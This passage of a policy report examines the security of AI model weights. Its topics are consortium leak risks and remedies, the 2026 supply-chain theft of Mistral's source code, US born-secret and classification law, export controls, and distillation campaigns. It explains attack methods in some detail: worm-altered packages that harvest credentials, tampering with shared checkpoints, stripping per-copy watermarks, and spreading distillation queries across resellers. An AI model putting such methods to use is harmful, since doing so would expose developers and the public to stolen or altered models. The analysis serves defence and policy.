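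A leak can still matter because it brings the release forward, may come before the safety work, and may expose data the developer had no right to use. How much each of these matters depends on the project.

A leak shortly before release would do OpenEuroLLM little harm. It might embarrass the partners or spoil an announcement, but a rival would get the model at most a few months before it could download it legally. An early leak would do more harm if a company planned to sell early access, or if the model's abilities were new enough that defenders needed time to prepare.

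The lack of safety work in a leaked checkpoint also matters less here. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* warns that the published model "has not been instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered" and should not serve as a chatbot without further work. A leaked checkpoint would therefore be no more dangerous than the official release. A leak does more damage if the developer is still testing for dangerous abilities and might withhold the model depending on the results.

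Unlicensed data is the most serious of the three for a public project. Oepen and colleagues stress that they include datasets in their collection without judging whether the project may legally use them, which other teams check later. If lawyers found a problem after training, the developer could withhold the model or retrain it without the disputed text. A leak would remove that choice, and users might be able to extract some of the text from the weights. OpenEuroLLM has reduced this risk by choosing publicly available datasets. It is also publishing its training data and, according to KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026), the summary of that data required by the EU's AI Act. A leak would be much more damaging for the Naver-led consortium, which has records from power companies and banks.

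The reply also leaves out tampering. Someone who can write to a shared checkpoint folder could alter the weights before release, and open publication would then spread the altered model to companies and public services that trust the source. Open publication also makes an easy defence possible. The project could publish a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint as soon as training produced it, so that anyone could later check that the file had not changed.

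### Remedies and their costs

The most effective way to prevent partners from leaking weights is to keep the model at one centre and have the other partners send it questions or evaluation jobs over the network. In the illustrative count, this reduces the number of people who can copy the weights from 200 to 10. But someone has to pay for the chips that keep the model available, and all the partners have to stop work when the host goes offline. Researchers who study the model's internal workings or train it further need more than its answers, so they would have to run their jobs at the host centre under supervision. A single host would also undo OpenEuroLLM's effort to avoid depending on one machine.

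A consortium that must distribute copies can put a different watermark in each partner's weights, so that it can tell which partner received a leaked copy. The Mistral case suggests that this method has limits. The watermark did not deter the employee, and Mensch did not say whether it helped identify the source. Two partners might also find and remove the marks by comparing their copies, and investigators could blame an honest partner whose copy a hacker had stolen. On a shared supercomputer, all partners read the same file, so giving each one a marked copy would increase the number of copies, which the consortium should be trying to reduce.

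Setting access to expire is less demanding. An evaluation team might need a checkpoint for three weeks, after which its permission would end unless somebody renewed it. The computing centres tie access mainly to the life of a project, which can last for years. Shorter permissions mean more paperwork, and occasionally a job fails overnight because a permission has expired. They also don't affect copies that users have already downloaded, so they work best when the weights stay on the centre's machines.

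All these measures require someone who can impose them. A lead partner with authority over security could refuse access, inspect how others store the weights, and cut off a member after a break-in without waiting for a vote. It could also require every partner to report a suspected loss within a day. AIST's break-in happened partly because about 50 departments were left to handle much of their own security, and the members of a consortium are far more independent than departments. Companies may object to inspections by a competing partner, and a university that coordinates research well may have no security staff to spare. The computing centres also control their own machines, whatever the partners agree.

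For OpenEuroLLM's fully open models, fingerprints and a clear point of contact for incidents would probably be enough. The stricter measures make sense for versions that partners train on confidential data, and for any consortium that plans to keep its weights closed. Such a consortium should settle who has the authority to impose these measures in its founding agreement, because a partner that already holds the weights has little reason to accept new limits on them.

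## The theft of source code from Mistral AI

A government that relies on one company avoids the risk of a consortium's partners leaking weights, but it depends heavily on that company's security. France relies heavily on Mistral AI, a Paris startup. In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories, which store a project's files and their history. Mistral confirmed that intruders had entered its code-management system. Nobody has shown that the intruders took any model weights.

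### Mistral's work for the French state

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral, which develops both open-weight models and proprietary software, according to ForkLog. Investors valued it at €12 billion in September 2025. A year later it raised €3 billion, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*.

The armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a first agreement with Mistral in March 2025, the Ministère des Armées announced. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) sets out a trial of the Mistral Medium model across several ministries, which the economy ministry and the state's digital directorate arranged that autumn. Mistral had not published that model's weights at the time. In December the armed forces ministry gave Mistral a three-year framework agreement, according to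 Army Recognition. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the agreement also lets affiliated bodies use Mistral's models and software. One of these bodies is the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. Mistral also does research with AMIAD on robotics and embedded systems (Mistral, 2026).

In May 2026, thieves were offering Mistral's source code for sale. That same week, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was promoting a cybersecurity model for banks without access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Part of Mistral's appeal is that it is not American. "You can't have the French military's source code scanned by Mythos," Mensch said, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026).

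Mistral's most advanced model, Large 4, is now open. The company had announced it by October 7, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported its release on October 29. Rakt's *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?* (2026) presents it as a cybersecurity AI for France that nobody can shut off. Mistral still has unreleased models, customers' versions and proprietary software to protect.

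### How a supply-chain attack works

Programmers usually build programs partly from ready-made components, called packages, which they download from public collections such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Many packages automatically download others. In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker alters a component that the target already trusts. The target's computers then download and run the malicious code, often as part of a routine update.

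TeamPCP appeared in late 2025 and turned this into a cycle, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Its malware stole login details from programmers who installed an altered package. Some of them maintained their own packages, and the group could use their login details to publish altered versions of those too. A worm, a program that spreads by itself, automated part of the process.

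AI developers are attractive targets because their programmers' machines often hold keys to cloud storage and large computing clusters. In March 2026 TeamPCP altered LiteLLM, a free tool that connects users to more than 100 language models. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the security company CloudSEK found that the attack collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

### The attack in May 2026

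In May the group's worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, got into TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that TanStack is downloaded more than 177 million times a week. The malware searched for programmers' passwords, cloud keys and SSH keys.

Mistral (2026) said in its security advisory that the attack involved an affected developer device. The worm published altered versions of Mistral's software development kits, the packages that customers use to connect their programs to its models. The npm versions were available from 22:45 UTC on May 11 until 01:53 the next morning, according to GitLab. An altered Python package went online soon after midnight and stayed up for about three hours.

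The npm versions were harmless because they called a file that did not exist, but the Python version worked. Loading it on a Linux machine started a background process that collected login details. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, attributed the Python version to TeamPCP's worm before six o'clock that morning. Mistral told anyone who had installed an altered package to clean the machine and replace every password and key accessible from it.

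Within days, TeamPCP advertised about 5 gigabytes of Mistral's code for $25,000. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* lists training systems, fine-tuning projects and benchmarking tools among the material for sale. The group promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish everything for free if nobody bought the code within a week.

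### What the thieves claimed and what Mistral confirmed

| | TeamPCP's offer | Mistral's account |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | About 450 repositories, including code for training and running models | Intruders entered the code-management system but did not reach the core repositories |
| Research | Code for experiments and future projects | Intruders did not compromise the research and testing environments |
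| Customers | No customer data reported in the offer | Altered packages were online briefly; hosted services and user data were unaffected |
| Model weights | None reported in the offer | No specific statement |

Mistral's advisory reports "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" and does not mention repositories. Mistral made the admission about the code-management system in a statement to the news site BleepingComputer, and TechRadar quotes that statement. Both accounts could be accurate if the worm copied a key from the developer's device and someone used it to download code from an outside hosting service.

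Something similar very probably happened at CrowdSec, a French security company. CrowdSec (2026) believes that the TanStack malware stole a key that could read the company's private code. *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the thief used the key to copy about 170 private repositories through a former employee's account.

The thieves probably took some of Mistral's code, since the company confirmed the break-in. How much they took and how sensitive it was are less certain. Hackread noted in May that no public evidence confirmed the repositories were genuine, and TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* also treated the claims as unverified. Mistral did not define "core", and code it considers peripheral, such as a fine-tuning tool, might still interest a competitor. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major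 Data Breach*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists training data among the stolen material, but neither the reported offer nor Mistral's statement supports this.

The archive's size is the best evidence of whether it contains model weights. At two bytes per parameter, its 5 gigabytes would hold a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Large 4 uses 49 billion parameters for each token it processes, according to Netzwoche's *Mistrals neues KI-Modell ist riesig, glänzt in Cybersecurity* (2026), and those alone would fill 98 gigabytes. The archive might include a small test model, but it is far too small to hold the weights of a flagship model.

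The thieves could have used a stolen key elsewhere without advertising what they found. Mistral's statement about its research environments is evidence against this, but it is the company's own account. Mistral also closed its investigation on May 14, three days after the altered packages first appeared. CrowdSec, a company that detects attacks, learned of its own loss only in September, from an outside website.

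### The second offer

On September 17 somebody advertised source code on a criminal forum under the title "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". Mistral denied that anyone had broken into its systems (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). TechRadar's Amir (2026) wrote in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code on sale looked much like the material from May.

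Resale of the May code is the most likely explanation, and it would be consistent with Mistral's denial. It would also make the original theft more credible, because a seller would still have had the files four months later.

By then many people could have had the files. TeamPCP had shared its stolen data with other gangs in return for a percentage of any ransom, according to Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026). Australian police had arrested two alleged members, aged 21 and 23, on August 26, but the arrests could not retrieve any copies that other people already had. The men face 14 charges between them. iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group* reports a police estimate that the hackers stole more than 500,000 login credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data across the whole campaign.

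### What the code is worth

A rival could use training code to avoid some expensive trial and error. Such code typically shows how a developer filters its data, spreads the work over thousands of chips and restarts a run after a failure. Notes on experiments also show which ideas did not work. The rival would still have to train a model, as would anyone using the documents Ding took from Google. But for a company that publishes its best weights, these methods may be the more valuable secret.

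Inference code, which runs a finished model, is worth less by itself. Good public software for running open-weight models already exists, and Mistral wants customers to run Large 4 on their own machines. The code would matter more to someone who had stolen the weights of an unreleased model with an unusual design, because it would contain the architecture needed to run that model.

The stolen code could show a later intruder how the network is laid out, as employees' emails apparently did at AIST. It may also contain passwords left in by mistake. A thief can also search the code for flaws at leisure, without setting off any alarm at the company. AI has made finding flaws much easier, which is presumably one reason Mensch did not want an American model reading the French military's code.

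CrowdSec played down its own loss, arguing that its product depends on a network of users that nobody can copy, and that most of the code had changed a great deal in four months. The argument about changing code applies to Mistral too. Passwords are easy to replace and server names change, so stolen information about its systems goes out of date. The argument about the network applies less well, because anyone with enough chips can use a good training method.

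### The asking price

The $25,000 asking price came to about $56 per repository. According to Hackread, the same group offered 3,800 repositories from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service that stores much of the world's software, for $95,000, or $25 each. The comparison is crude because a repository can contain a whole product or a few lines of code, but Mistral's code was evidently not unusually cheap for this seller.

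The price is a poor measure of what the code cost Mistral to write or how much it could help a competitor. A reputable company could not risk buying it, and other buyers could not fully check the contents or make the thieves delete their copies. TeamPCP was also bad at making money. Mon Guide Finance reports that Austin Larsen, a Google threat analyst, estimated that the group earned only tens of thousands of dollars from its stolen credentials. The group's alleged leader told KrebsOnSecurity that his share was about $20,000.

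The $25,000 price suggests that the sellers did not think they had the weights of a valuable unreleased model or a working way to get them, since they would probably have advertised either and asked for more. This is modest evidence, because young criminals in a hurry may not have recognised what they had. An intelligence agency could easily have afforded the code and bought it through an intermediary without breaking into anything.

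### State adversaries and public software

The same campaign also hit much larger firms and the European Commission. OpenAI confirmed a breach linked to the TanStack attack on May 14, according to headlines collected in ThreatCluster's *Mistral AI* (2026), and Mon Guide Finance lists OpenAI employees' computers among the victims. CPO Magazine reports that attackers stole GitHub's repositories after a developer installed an altered version of Nx Console, a programming tool with over two million installations. The break-in at Mistral is therefore weak evidence that it was more careless than its competitors.

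Because Mistral supplies an army, it also faces that army's adversaries, but its programmers use the same free software packages as everyone else. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told KrebsOnSecurity that TeamPCP was neither a state actor nor quite organised crime. The group drew attention to itself and left evidence behind. A foreign intelligence service with the same stolen key would have had good reason to stay quiet and look for a way to get from the code to the model weights.

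A break-in at an AI supplier can also expose its customers. *Notion AI : des conversations d'utilisateurs exposées après une double cyberattaque* (Lazzaroni, 2026) describes how intruders who broke into Fireworks AI in October also obtained users' conversations with the AI assistant in Notion, an office software product. A ministry can avoid that kind of loss by running Mistral's models on its own machines. But it still has to install Mistral's updates, and an attacker who could alter those would not need to break into the ministry. In May, the worm was able to publish altered packages under Mistral's name for a few hours.

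A short delay before installing updates would have stopped those particular packages, because every altered Mistral package had disappeared within four hours. In late July GitHub introduced a three-day waiting period in its tool for fetching updates automatically, so that somebody has time to notice a malicious version. Waiting also postpones urgent repairs, so developers need a way to let those through. Storing the weights separately, where no key on a programmer's computer gives access to them, remains the more important precaution.

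A state customer could use its contracts to require both precautions and the reporting of stolen code. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report actively exploited flaws and serious incidents. That might cover a tampered package, but it is less clear whether it would cover training code copied from a company's private repositories.

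## The born-secret rule and the classification of state-held weights

A contract can require a company to guard its weights and report a theft, but it binds only the company. A government can classify the weights if it wants to decide who may see them and punish anyone who passes them on. The United States has one set of secrecy rules for nuclear information and another for everything else, and neither was written with AI models in mind.

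### Two routes to secrecy

Under the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment it exists. The law calls it Restricted Data, which covers "all data concerning" the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. No official has to stamp a document, and the rule applies no matter who wrote it or whether the writer ever saw a government file. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) pointed out in *‘Born Classified’* that the government need not show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

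Under the U.S. Code, information stops being Restricted Data only when the government decides that publishing it poses no "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Department of Energy now makes that decision. Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the person intends that result. The government can also ask a court to block a planned disclosure.

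Most other secrets fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. An authorised official must decide to classify the information and be able to describe the damage its disclosure could do to national security. The government must also own or control the information, or have commissioned it. This condition covers weights that a contractor trains for the Department of Energy but not weights that a company trains with its own money.

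The order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. But it lets them classify a collection of harmless facts if the collection reveals something the separate facts do not. A model trained on thousands of unclassified datasets could arguably be such a collection.

### The Progressive case

The best-known test of the born-secret rule is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance and little scientific training, had spent about six months using published material and interviews with government employees to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, planned to print the result as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Its editor thought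 official secrecy was oppressive and ineffective.

On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued. On March 26 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction banning publication of the disputed passages while the case continued. As far as Warren knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

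Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement with the article's help, because the work takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on failed approaches. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s, who made a basic error about chain reactions that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also thought wrongly allowing publication would be the worse mistake, because it could lead to a nuclear war that nobody could undo, while a later court could correct an unjustified ban.

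A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Officials had declassified it and a similar report by mistake, and both had been publicly available for several years. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin held that this error had not put the reports in the public domain, and it left the injunction in place. Judge Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read them.

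In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter included a bomb design that Hansen had worked out from public sources. The government then dropped its case as pointless, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

No higher court ruled on the injunction. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent, but other judges do not have to follow it. Nobody knows whether the Supreme Court would let the government suppress conclusions that a private person drew from public sources. Warren relied heavily on the destructive power of the hydrogen bomb, so his reasoning would be harder to apply to a model that is merely good at hacking or designing materials.

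### Applying the rules to model weights

Whether weights are classified depends on what the developer trained the model on, who owns it, and what a user can extract from it.

| Weights | Atomic Energy Act | Executive Order 13526 | State of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that a weapons laboratory trains on Restricted Data | Almost certainly applies | Could also apply to other secrets in the training data | Mostly clear |
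| A company's model on a classified network | Applies only if the laboratory adds Restricted Data | Does not apply to the original just because of where a copy is stored | Clear for the original, less so for adapted versions |
| A private model that can produce weapons information unaided | May apply to its answers, and perhaps to its weights | Does not apply without government ownership or control | Disputed |

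A weapons laboratory has to protect a model trained on Restricted Data as carefully as the data itself, because anyone with the weights might be able to extract that data. It is less clear how such a model could ever be declassified, since nobody can reliably find and remove every trace of a fact from billions of weights the way a reviewer can black out the sensitive lines of a report. Compressed or fine-tuned versions would probably have to stay classified too. A laboratory that wants to share a model with universities would do better to train it without Restricted Data.

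Los Alamos, for example, installed OpenAI's o3 on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network. This did not make the weights secret, and OpenAI was selling access to the same model elsewhere. Los Alamos would still have to treat the drive holding its copy as classified, because the drive had been connected to a classified machine. Researchers' questions and the model's answers could also be secret.

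If the laboratory trained the model further on weapons data, the new version would very probably be Restricted Data, even though most of its abilities came from OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers could not inspect that version without clearances, and the company might never get it back. The law does not clearly settle who would own it, so the contract has to specify the owner.

Lawyers disagree most about privately developed models that can produce weapons information without access to secrets. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* distinguishes between closed and open models. A company that runs a closed model can filter its answers, so perhaps only an answer containing weapons information would be Restricted Data. Filters are very hard to enforce on an open-weight model, and if users can retrieve the information, the weights themselves might be born secret.

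Zhang and Henderson also think prosecutors could use a developer's own warnings to show that it had "reason to believe" its model could cause harm. Anthropic, for instance, wrote in October 2024 that its models were getting substantially closer to posing real chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Using such warnings as evidence would be unfortunate, because it would give developers a reason not to publish their safety test results.

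The case against treating weights as Restricted Data is that being able to work something out is different from having a record of it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the paper, but it could hardly have classified his ability to produce it. A model is harder to categorise because it may have memorised one part of an answer and worked out another, and outsiders often cannot tell which part is which.

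Another dispute is whether the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects weights as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They cite a 1990s appeals court decision on encryption software, which they read as denying protection to code that instructs a machine and does not address people. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats free-speech protection for code as a real limit on regulation. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech safeguards.

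Mark and Scher's view of weights seems more plausible, since nobody reads a weight file to learn its author's opinions. The government could therefore probably restrict a set of weights more easily than a magazine article. A paper explaining how to train the model is much more like Morland's article, and Mark and Scher expect courts to presume a ban on publishing it unconstitutional.

A developer without cleared staff cannot check whether its model's bomb design would work, and an official who corrected the design would reveal the secret. In the *Progressive* case, scientists at Argonne complained that the government had tacitly confirmed in its court filings that Morland was largely right. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a testing process, because smaller developers cannot count on the private conversations that large companies have with officials. Foreign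 developers are mostly beyond the Act's practical reach, so a university abroad might publish a model that an American company could not.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Mark and Scher find no existing authority to classify private AI research and think Congress would have to grant it. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes treating the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets, with cleared staff and government-audited data centres. The proposal is somewhat more credible because Arnold has written extensively about the harm of excessive secrecy. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go further and apply a version of the born-secret rule to restricted AI research.

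The nuclear comparison has an important weakness, because building a bomb takes plutonium or enriched uranium as well as secret knowledge, and both materials are hard to get. Someone with stolen weights needs only computing power, which almost anyone can buy. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may be part of the reason nobody outside governments is widely reported to have a nuclear weapon, but the difficulty of getting the materials may be another.

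Classification rules would also have to keep up with the technology. According to Mark and Scher, a major federal rule can need two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a public comment period that usually lasts 30 to 60 days, for a total of up to 240 days, not counting drafting. Rules on military or foreign affairs can skip the comment period, and Congress could exempt an AI agency from other steps.

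### Export controls on weights

The government can also use export controls to restrict privately owned weights without classifying them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted open weights because officials judged that the benefits of publishing them currently outweighed the risks. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* found no clear indication of what form the replacement would take or when it would come.

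The rule would have affected very few national developers, since most of them build smaller models or publish their weights. It would also have done little to stop theft directly, because theft bypasses export licensing.

On June 12, 2026, the department used its export powers much more abruptly, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The models came back on July 1. Read literally, the order would also have required licences for Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

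Whether using a model online counts as an export is debatable, because the customer receives answers but not the weights. The government's motive is also disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the shutdown arbitrary and suggested that it had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military use than with the danger of the models.

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, setting up voluntary reviews of new models. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) says the order directs security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers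 from sharing models with foreign governments. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objected that most staff at AI companies have no clearance and so may be unable to read the rules they are supposed to follow.

The shutdown may have increased the number of places where weights can be stolen. A foreign ministry that lost access to a US model for almost three weeks has good reason to pay for its own. So controls meant to keep a few American models out of foreign hands can encourage other countries to build more models, often at institutions with weaker security than Anthropic's.

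### The British approach

Britain's National Security Act 2023 depends much less on who owns the information or whether an official has classified it. The Act criminalizes obtaining or disclosing "protected information", which includes any information that is restricted, or would reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the country's safety or interests. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

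An unreleased model on Isambard-AI could qualify if its developers restricted access for national security reasons, even if a university owned it. That makes the British law better suited than the American executive order to models built by universities. But prosecutors have to show both a link to a foreign power and that the accused knew, or should have known, that the conduct harmed the country's safety or interests. Someone like the enthusiast who leaked Mistral's weights would probably escape this charge. Britain's older Official Secrets Act requires no link to a foreign power, but it applies mainly to officials and government contractors, and the usual maximum sentence is two years.

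### Leaks from classified systems

Classification gives a developer the kind of vetting, buildings and networks that weapons laboratories already have. It also makes prosecution easier. Jack Teixeira, a US Air National Guardsman, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He apparently wanted to impress friends and had no link to a foreign government, yet he received 15 years in prison, while Linwei Ding received less than one year for stealing AI secrets from Google.

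Teixeira's case also shows that clearances and prison sentences do not always prevent leaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor and former systems administrator, took documents from the National Security Agency, about 1.5 million according to a congressional committee. He then left the country, and the United States has been unable to try him.

The theft of the CIA's hacking tools is the closest parallel to a theft of weights, because the stolen material was software. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied the files in spring 2016 and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them as Vault 7 in March 2017. The CIA's internal review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Even the lower figure exceeds the size of a model with 70 billion parameters, and the higher one equals the size of 17 models with a trillion parameters each.

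The reviewers found that staff in Schulte's unit shared administrator passwords, that there were no effective controls on removable drives, and that users could access old data indefinitely. They also said that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known. By the time Schulte was sentenced to 40 years, partly for unrelated crimes, anyone could download the tools.

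Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all had clearances and technical jobs. Their cases show that cleared technical staff can be a source of leaks, although we cannot infer from them how often classified systems leak. Technical staff are also the people most likely to be able to copy a model's weights, so a classified network needs the same limits on copying and the same two-person approval as any other place that stores weights.

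### The price of secrecy

Secrecy has sometimes worked very well. In 1940, before any law required it, physicists in the United States agreed not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. As Mark and Scher recount, German scientists got this measurement wrong, rejected graphite and spent the war trying to get enough heavy water. But that secret was a single result, known to a small group who all wanted to keep it, whereas a national model is supposed to have many users.

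The German error also illustrates the main scientific drawback of secrecy, which is that mistakes last longer when outsiders cannot check the work. In August 1953 American newspapers announced that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb. The device was a less advanced type, but secrecy prevented the scientists who knew this from correcting the story. Classifying a model would create the same problem for safety testing, because independent researchers would need clearances to look for dangerous behaviour.

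Classification would also exclude many of the people who build national models. Access to Restricted Data normally requires both a clearance and US citizenship, and the Atomic Energy Act forbids sharing it with other countries except under special agreements. In a European consortium with members in nine countries, every government would need to accept the others' vetting before the researchers could work together on a classified checkpoint.

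Permits are one way to soften these rules. The Code of Federal Regulations provides them for private companies and individuals who need Restricted Data for civilian nuclear work. A similar permit could let selected universities test a classified model, though it would suit a few dozen researchers better than the thousands who use a national supercomputer.

Labs have little legal choice but to accept the burdens of classification for models trained on nuclear weapons data. Those burdens may also be justified for a closed model adapted to a ministry's secret files. They are much harder to justify for a model that its developers plan to publish in a few months, because a separate store would protect it until then.

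## What a thief would gain from a model behind the frontier

A sceptic could doubt that most national models need much protection, because a thief gains only the capabilities that nobody can already get free or cheaply. By late 2026 anyone could download a very capable model, so stealing a weaker one would have meant taking a large risk for very little gain.

### National models and the best free model

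The best free alternative is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot introduced it on October 23 and published the weights on November 4, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anyone can download all 2.8 trillion parameters from the model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

The testing company Artificial Analysis rates models on an index that combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. On version 5, launched in October, Kimi scored 46 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). National models are well below both. In early November, a model from the US company Thinking Machines scored 31. *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that this would be the highest score for any open-weight model from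 outside China once the company published the weights. Every open national model from South Korea, Europe or the Gulf on the index must therefore have scored lower. That put them about 15 points or more behind Kimi, which was 12 behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Scores for individual national models are available from the summer, when Artificial Analysis still used version 4. They can be compared with one another but not with the scores above, because models generally scored higher on that version. The Korean scores come from 서's *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (2026), the Abu Dhabi score from 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026), and the score for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, from *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

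| Model | Developer | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 57 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies, South Korea | 47 |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi | 47 |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage, South Korea | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, South Korea | 31 |

All six developers have published weights. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) explains how the Korean licences differ. SK Telecom and LG allow commercial use and modification, while Motif requires written permission for commercial use. Someone willing to break the law could ignore Motif's terms and use the published weights, so they would not need to break into its network.

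The index is an imperfect guide to what a model is worth, partly because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. When Artificial Analysis moved most of the index to private questions and gave more weight to long practical tasks, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The index also does not test how well a model writes Korean or knows Swiss law, though such skills are much of the reason governments pay for national models. A foreign propaganda office might value fluent Korean more than skill at physics, but it can download a model that writes fluent Korean instead of stealing one.

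The gap can also be measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a companion index designed for comparisons over long periods. On December 3, Kimi scored 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. A thief who stole the best publicly available closed model would therefore gain a lead of about three months over someone who downloaded Kimi, if open-weight models keep up their recent pace. A national model that scores below Kimi would give the thief no lead.

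Anyone without the hardware to run Kimi can pay to use it by the token. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists it at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is far more capable, costs $8 and $40, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The state operations that SL4 is meant to stop can employ 100 specialists for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. An agency would have no good reason to spend that much stealing an ordinary chatbot that is worse than a free one.

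### Distillation as an alternative to theft

A company that wants more than open-weight models offer can also distil a frontier model by paying for access and training its own model on the answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

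The companies allegedly used resellers that hid where the customers were, shared subscriptions among teams of developers, and spread their requests over several suppliers so that no single supplier saw the whole campaign. This violates the American companies' terms of use but doesn't require entering a protected network. The agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between suppliers, and subtly degrading the answers given to suspected distillers.

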